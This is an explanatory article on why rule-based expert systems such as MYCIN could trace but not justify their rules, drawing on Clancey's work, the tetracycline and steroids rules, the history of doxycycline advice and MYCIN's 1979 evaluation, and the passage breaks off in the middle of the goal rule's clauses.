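# Why rule-based systems cannot justify their inferences

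## What a rule-based system can say about its own reasoning

A rule-based system is a computer program that stores knowledge as if-then rules and reaches conclusions by applying them to the facts of a case. The "if" part of a rule is its premise, which consists of one or more conditions called clauses, and the "then" part is its conclusion. From the 1970s onward, researchers wrote programs of this type, called expert systems, to match the judgement of specialists in medicine, chemistry and other fields. Part of their appeal was that they could list the rules and facts behind their advice. But they usually couldn't explain why a rule was true, because they didn't contain the reasons for it. It is hard to determine whether the fault lay in the if-then format or in what the builders chose to write down in it.

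### MYCIN and the steroids rule

Much of the evidence comes from MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on which organisms were probably causing a bacterial infection and which drugs to give. The sample consultation that van Melle prints in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* concerns a 55-year-old man with an unidentified organism in his blood. MYCIN asks about fifty questions, including the organism's stain and shape, where it probably entered the body, and whether the man has a fever. It then lists four possible organisms and recommends a single drug, gentamicin, at a calculated dose to cover all four.

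The knowledge behind such advice sat in the rules, about 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Physicians stated them in English, and programmers turned them into LISP, a programming language. William Clancey, who joined the project as a doctoral student, later took many of them apart, and the one he examined most closely is Rule 543, the "steroids rule". In slightly simplified English it runs:

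If
1. the infection that needs treatment is meningitis, and
2. the case offers only circumstantial evidence, and
3. the infection is bacterial, and
4. the patient is receiving corticosteroids,

then there is evidence that *E. coli*, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is causing the infection.

Meningitis is an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and corticosteroids are drugs that reduce inflammation. "Circumstantial" means the laboratory has not observed the organism directly, so the system has to infer it from the patient's history and condition. The rule also gives each organism a number, such as 0.4 for *E. coli* and 0.2 for *Klebsiella*, to express how strongly the premise supports it.

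### From a goal to a question

A separate part of the program, the interpreter, determines which rules to try. It uses backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back through the rules that could establish it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* shows that an entire consultation results from one attempt to apply the goal rule, Rule 092: if some organism requires treatment, and the system has also considered organisms that the cultures did not reveal, then compile a list of suitable drugs and pick the best.

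At first the program has no data on whether any organism requires treatment, so the first clause becomes a goal. The interpreter fetches a ready-made list of all the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal and tries them in turn. One of them, Rule 090, applies if the organism is associated with significant disease, so significance becomes the next goal, with its own list of rules. Rule 038 makes an organism probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, so the interpreter now needs the site of the culture. No rule infers the site, so the program displays a question on the physician's screen.

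For laboratory data, such as the identity of an organism, the interpreter asks the physician first and tries the rules only if the physician does not know. For questions that require judgement even from a clinician, such as whether an organism is merely a contaminant of the sample, it tries the rules first and asks only if they yield nothing. It stores each answer so that it never asks the same question twice. It drops a rule as soon as one clause proves false, so the remaining clauses generate no questions.

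The search is also broader than a single rule suggests. To check whether the infection is meningitis, the first clause of Rule 543, the interpreter tries every rule that draws a conclusion about the infection, not only those that conclude "meningitis". As Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, it pursues this more general goal first and only then checks whether meningitis is among the results.

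### The arithmetic of certainty

Most medical rules have exceptions, so MYCIN attaches a certainty factor to every fact and rule. This is a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. A value of 1 means the conclusion is definitely true, -1 means it is definitely false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence for and against it balances. MYCIN gives a physician's answer a value of 1 unless the physician enters a lower one.

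The interpreter takes the lowest certainty factor among a rule's clauses as the certainty of the premise, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, the combined factor is *a* + *b*(1 - *a*). The second rule thus closes a fraction *b* of the gap between *a* and 1. The result never exceeds 1 and does not depend on the order of the rules.

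Suppose an alcoholic adult certainly has meningitis and is certainly receiving steroids, and the system has put the certainty that the infection is bacterial at 0.8. The lowest factor in the premise of Rule 543 is then 0.8, so the rule supports *E. coli* with 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Rule 535, which links alcoholism in adults with bacterial meningitis to *E. coli* with a factor of 0.2, contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Together the two rules give 0.32 + 0.16 × (1 - 0.32), or about 0.43.

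A clause whose factor is 0.2 or less counts as not satisfied, a threshold that the builders chose by trial. The physicians who supplied the rules also supplied the rules' factors. According to Clancey, the factor in a rule about causes generally combines how probable the organism is with how important it is to consider that organism when choosing treatment. A reader who sees only a figure such as 0.4 cannot separate the two judgements.

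### WHY and HOW

Explanation started as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an account by members of the MYCIN project, traces it to a command named RULE, which Shortliffe added so that he could see, in LISP, the rule the program was considering whenever it asked a question. The team soon realised that an English version would help physicians too, and wrote a translator that assembled one from stock phrases. Randall Davis then joined the project, turned RULE into WHY, and added another command, HOW. In a later survey of 200 physicians, the project found that good explanation was the most important requirement for a consultation program.

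The WHY and HOW commands both depend on a record that the program builds as it runs. Scott, Clancey and colleagues call this record the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node represents a goal and records the question or rules that the system used to pursue it, the outcome of each rule, and the reason for any failure. When a clause in a rule creates a new goal, the new node goes below the node that contains the rule. WHY moves up the tree to find the rule that made the current question necessary and the higher goal that the rule serves. It displays both, separating the clauses already established from those still open. HOW moves down the tree to the rules or answers that established a clause, or that could still establish it.

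Clancey reproduces a consultation in which question 23 is whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host (someone with low resistance to infection). Before answering, the physician types WHY three times.

1. The first WHY brings up the goal of finding out whether Smith is immunosuppressed. The link is Rule 343: if he is not a compromised host, he is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. The second brings up the goal of finding out whether he has received corticosteroids. The link is Rule 395: if he is not immunosuppressed, he has definitely not received them.
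3. The third brings up the goal of finding the organisms that cause the infection, and the link is Rule 543. Its first three clauses are already established. Only the one about steroids remains open.

The physician then answers no. Rules 343 and 395 both have a certainty factor of 1, so this answer settles the question about steroids, and Rule 543 fails at its fourth clause. The user can also ask about this afterwards. The program cites the fourth clause as the reason Rule 543 did not apply, Rule 395 as the source of the finding about steroids, and question 23 as the last question asked before that finding.

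Such an explanation is useful because it shows the physician that a question about general resistance was an indirect question about a drug, and the physician can object if the reasoning looks wrong. Scott and colleagues extended the explanations to negative questions, such as why the system had ruled out streptococcus. The program answers by finding the rules that could have identified streptococcus and showing why they did not apply.

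### Where the answers stop

If the physician had typed WHY a fourth time, MYCIN would have moved up again, to the goal rule and the choice of treatment. Typing HOW would have moved it down, to the evidence for meningitis. Neither command explains Rule 543 itself. However the physician asks, MYCIN cannot show what steroids have to do with *E. coli*, because the program contains nothing that connects the rule's fourth clause to its conclusion.

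A trace explanation shows which rules and facts a system used, based on the record of its run. A justification explains why a rule is reasonable in terms of the subject it is about. WHY and HOW both produce trace explanations. If someone had typed the wrong three organisms into Rule 543, the third WHY would have displayed the false rule in the same layout, and it would have looked just as authoritative. The trace would still have been correct, because the system would have used that rule.

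This fidelity makes a trace useful to a builder hunting for a faulty rule, and Davis chose it deliberately. His draft chapter *Explanation* (1980) describes TEIRESIAS, the program in which he developed the commands, and puts accuracy first among its design criteria, ahead of comprehensibility. He admits there to a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" and cover over the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour. The chapter also states its central assumption, that replaying a program's actions can explain them if the replay has the right level of detail. Davis took the use of one rule as the smallest unit, so the user can learn that a rule applied and what followed, but nothing more detailed.

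Davis argued that explanations could stop at the rules. Experts had supplied the rules while trying to set out their own knowledge, so the rules ought to be easy to follow, especially for people who know the field. That seems right for a specialist in infectious disease, who sees "corticosteroids" next to "*E. coli*" and fills in the connection that steroids weaken the defences that normally hold the body's own bacteria in check. But then the justification comes from the reader and not from the rule. Davis himself noted that replaying the steps has limits in other settings. A list of the arithmetic steps in analysing an electrical network, for example, would teach little physics.

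Clancey reports that Davis pointed out as early as 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge needed to respond to other meanings of "why", specifically rule justifications and knowledge about planning. This became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected to reuse the explanation facility almost unchanged, and was surprised by how little it helped students. Students need a reason to accept a rule, while a specialist may need only a reminder of it.

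In *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* (1990), Tong found that almost all commercial expert system shells had adopted MYCIN-style explanation. A shell is a ready-made interpreter to which the buyer adds rules, so the practice spread well beyond medicine.

### What the rules leave out

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into strategic, structural and support knowledge, and Rule 543 illustrates each of them.

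Strategic knowledge is the plan that determines which hypothesis or question comes next. A physician who deliberately asks about steroids before alcoholism is following a strategy. MYCIN may also put one question before the other, but only because it tries rules in the order they were entered, and a trace can only show that order.

Structural knowledge consists of the classes and relations that organise findings and diagnoses. The three organisms in Rule 543 are all gram-negative rods, a group that microbiologists define by stain and shape. A physician sees them as one family, but the rule lists only their names. Clancey found that MYCIN's knowledge base never explicitly states even that *E. coli* is a bacterium. This is partly because MYCIN's rule language cannot label a link. For example, a rule can state that there is no white blood cell count without a complete blood count, but it cannot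 state that the first is part of the second.

Support knowledge is Clancey's term for the causes, facts or statistics that justify a rule. For Rule 543 it is the effect of steroids on the immune system, and MYCIN cannot answer the physician's question about *E. coli* because it lacks this knowledge. MYCIN gave good advice without support knowledge, as it did without explicit strategy or structure, so its builders did not have to record it to make the program perform well. Clancey also examined several other knowledge-based programs of the period, including some that organised their knowledge quite differently from if-then rules, and found that none of them represented the support for what they contained.

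## Rules that state an association without its reason

In April 1975, three months after joining the MYCIN project, Clancey wrote an essay titled "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" The rule bars MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under 8 years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he understood all the words but not why the rule was correct. He also wondered how MYCIN could be said to reason if it did not understand the rule either.

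### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

The published paper that grew out of this puzzle supplies the missing chain. Clancey gives it four steps:

1. When a young child takes tetracycline, the drug binds to calcium (a process called chelation) and settles in the growing bones.
2. The deposits discolour the teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. Physicians should therefore not give the drug.

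The age limit in the rule stands for a stage of tooth development. According to *Doxycycline for Malaria Chemoprophylaxis and Treatment*, tetracyclines form a complex with calcium and phosphate that becomes part of any bone or tooth while it is hardening. A tooth stops exchanging calcium once it has hardened, so the stain is permanent. By age 8, almost all the teeth have formed, apart from the wisdom teeth.

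This chain is partly chemical and partly social, since the objection to dark teeth is that people dislike them. If a child has an infection that may be fatal and no other drug will work, a physician who knows the chain can see that the rule protects teeth, weigh that against the child's life, and prescribe the drug. MYCIN cannot make this judgment because its rule contains only an age and a prohibition, and the rule would be the same if tetracycline killed young children.

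The if-then format allows a programmer to add a clause that lifts the prohibition for life-threatening infections. But someone has to foresee the situation and know the reason behind the rule to write that exception. The system then handles that case and is no better prepared for others.

### Four kinds of reason

Many rules need much less explanation than this one. Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules into four kinds according to what justifies them.

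| Kind of rule | What justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The properties of a class | If an organism is a gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen, it may belong to the genus *Bacteroides* (0.6) |
| Cause | A process in which one thing brings about another | If the patient is under 8, do not prescribe tetracycline |
| World fact | Common knowledge | If the patient is male, he is not pregnant |
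| Domain fact | A definition within medicine | If the patient took a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs it poorly, the patient has not received it adequately |

Clancey thought that naming the property, fact or definition was enough to justify identification rules, world facts and domain facts. Causal rules need more, because each one stands in for a process. Following a suggestion by Szolovits and Pauker, he divided causal rules into three grades by how well scientists understand the process behind each one.

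The highest grade is a mechanism, where scientists can model the process well. The tetracycline rule comes close, since chelation explains both the stain and the age limit. The next grade down is a complication, where the direction of cause is clear but the conditions that produce the effect are not. Most of MYCIN's causal rules are complications. In rule 535, for example, alcoholism makes some kinds of meningitis more likely, but nobody can say exactly when it will cause them.

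The lowest grade is an empirical association, a correlation that nobody can explain. Clancey gives no example rule for this grade, but one of his other examples fits. Physicians treat low glucose in the cerebrospinal fluid as a sign of bacterial meningitis. Generations of medical students remembered this by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Researchers later discredited that explanation. The sign remained useful, but for anyone who knew no other explanation, the rule had become an empirical association.

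A rule's grade limits the justification its builder could have stored. For an empirical association, the only honest justification is a record of how often the two things occur together. MYCIN's certainty factors do not show a rule's grade, because a rule with a factor of 0.5 can rest on a well-understood cause or on a bare correlation.

### Why adding the cause is not simple

Adding rules for the missing steps still leaves the lowest rules without a stored reason. MYCIN's rule language could express a step such as "if a young child takes tetracycline, the drug settles in the growing bones", but that rule doesn't explain how the drug binds to calcium, under what conditions, or which ions take part. Clancey described the support for a causal rule as a tree in which every step rests on finer steps, and for tetracycline the tree soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. The builder has to stop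 somewhere, so a system that did not use rules would have the same limit.

So someone has to choose where the explanation stops, because the chemistry does not determine it. Clancey thought the choice depends on how deeply the listener needs to understand and what the listener already knows.

A system that contains the causal steps should not always use them to diagnose. Clancey considered rewriting MYCIN's rules to follow the route an organism takes through the body, but concluded that this would often not work, because physicians cannot observe many of the steps and often infer the route from the diagnosis. They turn to causes mainly when something is odd or when they want to check a conclusion. For example, if *Streptococcus viridans*, which normally lives in the mouth, turns up in the heart, a physician asks about recent dental work. In ordinary cases the intermediate steps are the same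 every time, so a physician gains nothing by going through them, and many of the physicians Clancey's team asked could not readily state them.

### Explaining a rule by generalising it

Clancey proposed that an explanation can stop when it connects the rule to a pattern the listener already knows. Most of MYCIN's rules against giving a drug are based on undesirable changes to the body, such as nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. Someone who learns that tetracycline discolours teeth can place the rule against giving it in this group, and is unlikely to ask why discoloured teeth are undesirable.

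He worked the idea out on the "leukopenia rule". If a complete blood count is available and the white cell count is below 2.5 units, the rule suggests *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.5) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5). The clause about the blood count is a screening clause, which merely stops MYCIN from asking for part of a test that nobody ran. The rest of the rule jumps from a number to three names. Clancey's expansion fills in the jump:

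1. A white cell count this low is leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells.
2. Leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression.
3. A patient with immunosuppression is a compromised host.
4. In a compromised host, bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.
5. These bacteria include the gram-negative rods and the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria found in the gut.
6. *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella* belong to these groups.

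The explanation starts with a measurement, generalizes it to a condition, links that condition to a general type of infection in step 4, and then narrows to particular organisms. Step 4 contains the main causal claim. Most of the other steps are structural knowledge, and MYCIN did not even have a term for leukopenia. The steroids rule also depends on step 4, so a student who understands one rule knows most of what is needed to understand the other.

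Clancey argued that someone who meets a medical rule first wants to know what part the finding plays in the infection as a whole. This kind of explanation moves to a more general level, whereas a chemist would explain a reaction in terms of atoms. People tend to picture an infection as a war, in which a compromised host is poorly defended, and they ask how steroids alter the immune system only later.

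An expert whom Clancey's team consulted also worked upward when he explained Rule 500, a table that divides the level of protein in the cerebrospinal fluid into five ranges, each with its own certainty factors for viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. He first reduced the table to two thresholds, thinking of a virus below 40 and of the other three causes above 100. He then said that low protein suggests an acute process and high protein a severe or long-lasting one. Finally, he explained that an infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates the production of protein.

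The leukopenia rule and the steroids rule both work through the compromised host. This generalisation explains why *E. coli* appears in both rules, but not why one gives it 0.75 and the other 0.4. A familiar pattern can also satisfy people without being true, as the story that bacteria eat glucose did. Clancey accepted that story as a memory aid for students, but it would not help a maintainer decide whether the glucose rule was still right.

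### Forty rules as steps of an infection

Clancey also wrote a program to show that a system could produce such explanations. In a bacterial infection, an organism typically enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, multiplies there and causes symptoms. The program took MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis and restated the findings in each as one or more of these steps.

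Clancey first removed the clauses in MYCIN's rules that only screen out questions or set the context. In the great majority of rules, this left a single clause, which he called the key factor. Where more than one remained, the extra clauses restricted the key factor for a medical reason. For example, a petechial rash (tiny spots caused by bleeding under the skin) is normally evidence for the bacterium *Neisseria*. The rule also requires that the patient does not have leukaemia, because leukaemia can cause the same rash. MYCIN's rule lists the two conditions side by side without stating that leukaemia is another possible cause of the rash.

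For the rule that links alcoholism to *Diplococcus* meningitis, the program printed two reasons. Alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs when the patient breathes in secretions, and it makes the patient a compromised host. The reader still has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and travels in the blood from the lungs to the brain's membranes. Clancey found that a rule's premise generally supports only one step of the script and leaves the others to be assumed. The leukopenia rule, for instance, supports only the claim that the patient is a compromised host, so by default the organisms are assumed to be ones already in the body.

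A short script and a few labels for the clauses were enough to give 40 rules some justification without changing the rules, which is good evidence that the builders could have recorded more than they did. But MYCIN did not need the script to reach a diagnosis, so an error in the script would not have affected the advice and could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Fitting the detail to the user

A fixed script gives every reader the same level of detail. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype that varies the detail with the user. The user rates their expertise from 1 to 10, and the builder has already scored every concept for complexity. The program mentions the concepts whose complexity lies between the user's expertise and two points above it, and always includes the first and last concepts in the chain.

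The main example is a chain from overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones. The glands raise the level of a chemical messenger called cyclic AMP, which makes the cells that break down bone more active. The bone releases calcium into the blood, the calcium passes into the urine, and stones form. A user with an expertise of 3 learns only that the overactive glands cause high blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program widens the range by two points and adds the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A user with an expertise of 7 who asks how the glands affect bone gets an answer about bone cells and cyclic AMP.

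Some concepts are simple but essential, so each concept also has an importance score. High blood calcium would be too simple to mention to a user with an expertise of 6 if only complexity counted. The program includes it because its importance is 8, two points above the user's level.

Wallis and Shortliffe ended the regress by letting the builder attach a short text that summarises the mechanism instead of breaking a step down further. The program displays this text to users for whom the rule is too complex. In one example, bilirubin compounds in the fluid around a foetus suggest that the foetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The inference runs from effect to cause, so the program first uses the stored text to explain how the breakdown leads to bilirubin in the fluid. It then lists other possible causes, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury, to show why the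 inference is uncertain. MYCIN could display a certainty factor but could not explain in this way why it was less than 1.

The method requires the builder to write the texts and choose every score by hand. Wallis and Shortliffe listed ways of calculating the scores as future work. A single number for expertise is also crude, since a kidney specialist may know little about pregnancy. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested that a fuller model would track different areas separately.

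### Warrant and backing

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had described a similar gap in ordinary argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Suppose someone argues that Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. If a listener asks what justifies the step from birthplace to nationality, the speaker can give what Toulmin called the warrant, that a person born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. If the listener then asks why anyone should accept the warrant, the speaker needs a different kind of answer, the backing, which here consists of the laws on nationality in British colonies. Toulmin also allowed for rebuttals, the circumstances in which the warrant does not apply, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

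In Toulmin's terms, a MYCIN rule is a warrant and the facts of the case are the data it applies to. The WHY and HOW commands can display the warrant, but the system stores no backing for it. Toulmin also held that backing differs from field to field, which fits Clancey's finding that some rules rest on definitions and others on causes. Toulmin's observation that argument could hardly begin if people demanded backing for every warrant supports Davis's argument that explanations could stop at the rules, at least when the user is a specialist.

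Toulmin's distinction between warrant and backing fits causal rules less well. His backing is a body of facts that supports a warrant, whereas the support for the tetracycline rule is an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own warrant. The last step also depends on the value judgement that discoloured teeth are worth avoiding. Clancey's tree of ever finer steps describes this support better.

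Toulmin's scheme explains why exceptions are so difficult for MYCIN. The exceptions to a rule, which Toulmin calls rebuttals to a warrant, come from the reason behind the rule, which he calls its backing. The law makes the nationality of Harry's parents relevant, and a fatal infection is an exception to the tetracycline rule because stained teeth are a minor harm compared with death. A system that has only the rule cannot work out its exceptions.

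### How the medical advice changed

The later history of the tetracycline rule shows how a stored reason helps the people who maintain a system. Early studies gave strong evidence against the older tetracyclines, finding stained teeth in 23 to 92% of exposed children. In 1963 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against giving tetracyclines to children under 8 unless the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, according to *Risk of Permanent Dental Staining Following Exposure to Newer-Generation Tetracycline Derivatives* (Machuca-Portillo, Suárez-Marchena and colleagues, 2026). Doxycycline, a newer tetracycline, came onto the market in 1967. It binds calcium less readily, but in 1970 it received the same warning label as the rest of the class.

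The warning affected the treatment of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease that kills more than 20% of untreated patients. Doxycycline is the most effective drug. In a 2012 survey reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 80% of clinicians correctly chose doxycycline for suspected cases in patients over 8, but only 35% did for younger children. Children under 10 made up less than 6% of cases but 22% of deaths. The CDC thinks the hesitation may have contributed to those deaths, though the figures alone cannot prove it.

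In 2015 researchers from the CDC and the Indian Health Service published a test of whether doxycycline stains young children's teeth. They studied children on an American Indian reservation with high rates of a tickborne disease that the drug treats, and dentists examined the children's teeth without knowing who had taken it. The Medical Letter, a bulletin on medicines, reports that the dentists found no staining in any of the 58 children who had taken doxycycline before the age of 8, or in any of the 213 who had not. CDC's announcement, *Misperceptions Keep Kids from Getting Lifesaving Treatment for Tickborne Diseases* (2015), suggested that for patients with this disease the warning about staining "may be doing more harm than good".

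Advice has since changed. In 2018 the American Academy of Pediatrics concluded that children of any age can safely take doxycycline for up to 21 days when they need it. CDC's *Clinical Care of Rocky Mountain Spotted Fever* recommends it as the first choice for patients of all ages. The FDA's label for *Vibramycin*, a brand of doxycycline, still restricts its use in children aged 8 or under, except for severe or life-threatening conditions such as anthrax and Rocky Mountain spotted fever.

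The evidence is still limited. Machuca-Portillo and colleagues could pool only three studies with a comparison group, one of them on a related drug, minocycline. The risk of staining was 0.7 percentage points higher in the exposed children (95% confidence interval from 1.5 points lower to 2.8 points higher). Machuca-Portillo and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low, and it applies to short courses.

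A maintainer deciding whether MYCIN's rule should cover doxycycline can learn from the rule alone only that both drugs are tetracyclines. The four-step chain shows that the answer depends on how much of the drug binds to calcium in the teeth, which has to be checked for each drug. Doxycycline's weaker binding was a reason to doubt that step long before the 2015 dental study tested it directly. The reason also helps with the age limit, which is 7 in Clancey's 1993 recollection of the rule and 8 in the published version. The rule gives no way to choose between them, but a maintainer who knows the reason can check the age at which the teeth finish forming.

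The chain would not have supplied the answer, however, because doxycycline's binding is weaker but not absent. Dentists had to establish what happens to teeth at the doses patients receive. The clinicians who avoided doxycycline also knew the reason for the warning. Jennifer McQuiston, who co-wrote the CDC study, said that many were worried about tooth staining. Their reason was sound for the older drugs, and it made a doubtful rule about a newer one seem well founded.

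In 1993, Clancey wrote that the project had originally thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He had come to prefer a design rationale, which records the shortcomings that earlier versions showed in use. For the tetracycline rule, a useful record would include the mechanism and the drugs and doses the evidence came from.

### Good advice without reasons

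*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, a blinded study by Yu, Fagan, Clancey and colleagues first published in 1979, provides the best evidence that MYCIN gave good advice without stored reasons. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

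Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
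|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5 to 62.5%) | 4.4 on average (3 to 5) | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest percentage of acceptable ratings. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant overall, but MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the study supports the claim that it performed as well as the specialists, not better. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small sample. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get acceptable ratings from most of the judges, it prescribed penicillin alone, and many of them wanted a second drug or a different combination. The physicians who had treated the patients also covered every organism,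 but in six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

The study could not have revealed the missing justifications, because nobody asked the prescribers for reasons. The judges saw drugs and doses. A rule copied from a good specialist produces the same prescription whether or not the system stores the reason for the rule.

The reasons matter more when a case falls outside what the rules anticipate. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people in California normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. A few years before he wrote, cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been there. Newspapers reported that unusual winds had carried the organism from the valley. A physician could make sense of this because people still got the disease through contact with the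 organism, and only the route to that contact had changed. Clancey does not report running MYCIN on these patients, but any rule that required travel to the valley as evidence for *Coccidioides* would not have applied to them. A programmer could have added a rule about the wind once the outbreak was understood, but would have needed to know why travel had mattered.

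## Dependencies hidden in the order of clauses and rules

Although "A and B" means the same as "B and A" in logic, the order of clauses can matter in MYCIN, because the interpreter stops at the first clause that fails and never asks the questions that later clauses would have raised. Swapping two clauses can change which questions a physician has to answer, even if the conclusion stays the same. The rule writers relied on this. MYCIN omits the reason for the tetracycline rule altogether, but it does include the knowledge behind a clause's position, although only as a place in a list.

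### One rule in two orders

Rule 535, the "alcoholic rule", has five clauses in Clancey's simplified English:

If
1. the infection that needs treatment is meningitis, and
2. the case offers only circumstantial evidence, and
3. the meningitis is bacterial, and
4. the patient is older than 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic,

then there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2) as the cause.

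Suppose the patient is five years old, the first three clauses hold, and the interpreter has no data yet on the child's age or drinking. The table shows what happens when the interpreter evaluates clauses 4 and 5 in the written order and in reverse.

| | Age before alcoholism | Alcoholism before age |
|---|---|---|
| Question the physician sees | How old is the patient? | Is the patient an alcoholic? |
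| Clause that fails | Older than 17 | Alcoholic |
| Question that never appears | Is the patient an alcoholic? | How old is the patient? |
| Evidence for *Diplococcus* or *E. coli* | None | None |
| What the trace can report | The rule failed because the patient is not older than 17 | The rule failed because the physician said the patient is not an alcoholic |

Both orders lead to the same medical result, but the second makes the physician answer an absurd question about a small child. Both traces are also accurate. A physician who asks why MYCIN skipped the question about alcohol will learn that clause 4 was false, but not what age has to do with alcohol. A reader who did not already know the connection could conclude that *Diplococcus* mainly infects adults.

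Swapping the last two clauses does not change the result for an adult. For a 40-year-old patient, suppose the certainties are 0.9 that the infection is meningitis, 1 that the evidence is only circumstantial, 0.8 that the meningitis is bacterial, 1 that the patient is older than 17, and 0.7 that the patient is an alcoholic. The interpreter keeps the lowest value so far as it works through the premise. These values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 in the written order, and 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 with the last two clauses swapped. Both end at 0.7 because the lowest of several numbers does not depend on their order. The rule then supports *Diplococcus* with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and *E. coli* with 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

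A builder who tested the rule only on adults would see nothing wrong with the swapped version, because both clauses are true and so the interpreter needs both facts whichever clause comes first.

The finished MYCIN had other protection against this question. In the consultation that van Melle prints, the patient's age is question 3, long before MYCIN tries any rule about meningitis. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* also describes a preview step that the builders added. Before working on a rule, the interpreter checks the whole premise and rejects the rule if known facts make any clause false. With the age on record, it would reject Rule 535 for a five-year-old wherever the age clause stood. The preview needs no knowledge about children, only the fact that one false clause makes the whole premise false. As *Additional Knowledge Structures* points out, the builders put it in the interpreter's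 code, where neither the user nor the rest of the program can examine it.

The order still matters when both facts are missing at the start. In another consultation, which Clancey reproduces, question 31 is whether the patient has ever had surgery and question 32 is whether the patient has had neurosurgery. If a rule listed the two clauses in the opposite order, MYCIN could ask about neurosurgery, receive a yes, and then ask whether the patient had ever had surgery.

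### What the age clause stands for

Clause 4, on the patient's age, comes before the clause on alcoholism because of an assumption that children are not alcoholics. It is a screening clause, like the blood count clause in the leukopenia rule. Clancey found three relations behind such clauses: a white cell count is part of a complete blood count, neurosurgery is a kind of surgery, and the link between age and alcoholism is a social fact. The rules represent all three the same way, by placing one clause before another.

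No other rule can use the assumption about children. If a second rule mentioned alcoholism without its own age clause, and nobody had entered the child's age, the interpreter would ask the user whether a five-year-old drank. So whoever writes such a rule has to remember to repeat the clause. The interpreter cannot derive the assumption from Rule 535, because that rule draws conclusions only about organisms.

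Besides preventing a question, clause 4 limits which patients the rule covers. If a 16-year-old is known to be an alcoholic, Rule 535 contributes nothing, because that clause is false. Whoever wrote the rule may have believed that alcoholism does not raise the risk of these infections in teenagers, but more probably wanted to avoid a silly question and chose a convenient age. A maintainer cannot tell which from the rule, and so cannot tell whether lowering the limit to 13 would correct the rule or damage it.

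Clancey observed that the relation between age and alcoholism is uncertain and ought to have a certainty factor. It cannot have one when it is written as a clause, because the patient's age is known and the clause is either true or false. As a result, the system applies an assumption that holds for most teenagers to all of them.

Rule authors also ordered clauses for efficiency. Shortliffe reports that they generally put the clauses that appear in the most rules first. Rule 042, for example, starts with the site of the culture. If the site is wrong, the interpreter drops the rule and doesn't need to know, for this rule, how the sample was collected. A clause can thus come early because a later question would be absurd without it, or merely because many other rules need the same fact. The rule doesn't show which reason applies, so a maintainer can't tell from it whether the order has to stay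 or whether changing it would only lead to some extra questions.

### Context clauses and the goal rule

Rule 535 begins with the same three clauses as Rule 543, the steroids rule. These context clauses specify the situation in which a rule applies, and so determine the order in which the interpreter pursues goals. The clause about meningitis comes first, so MYCIN determines whether the patient has meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial.

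A physician would find this order natural, since there is little point in classifying a disease the patient may not have. But Clancey notes that MYCIN cannot explain the order. In J. Smith's consultation, MYCIN's answer to the third WHY did not indicate that one context clause had to come before another. Clancey also notes that when 40 rules share the same first three clauses, the knowledge probably has some underlying structure. The rule writers repeated that structure in each rule and never stated it separately.

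Order matters most in Rule 092, the goal rule from which every consultation starts. In the version that Clancey prints, the premise has three clauses:

1. Gather information about the patient's cultures and current treatment.
2. Determine whether the organisms in the cultures need treatment.
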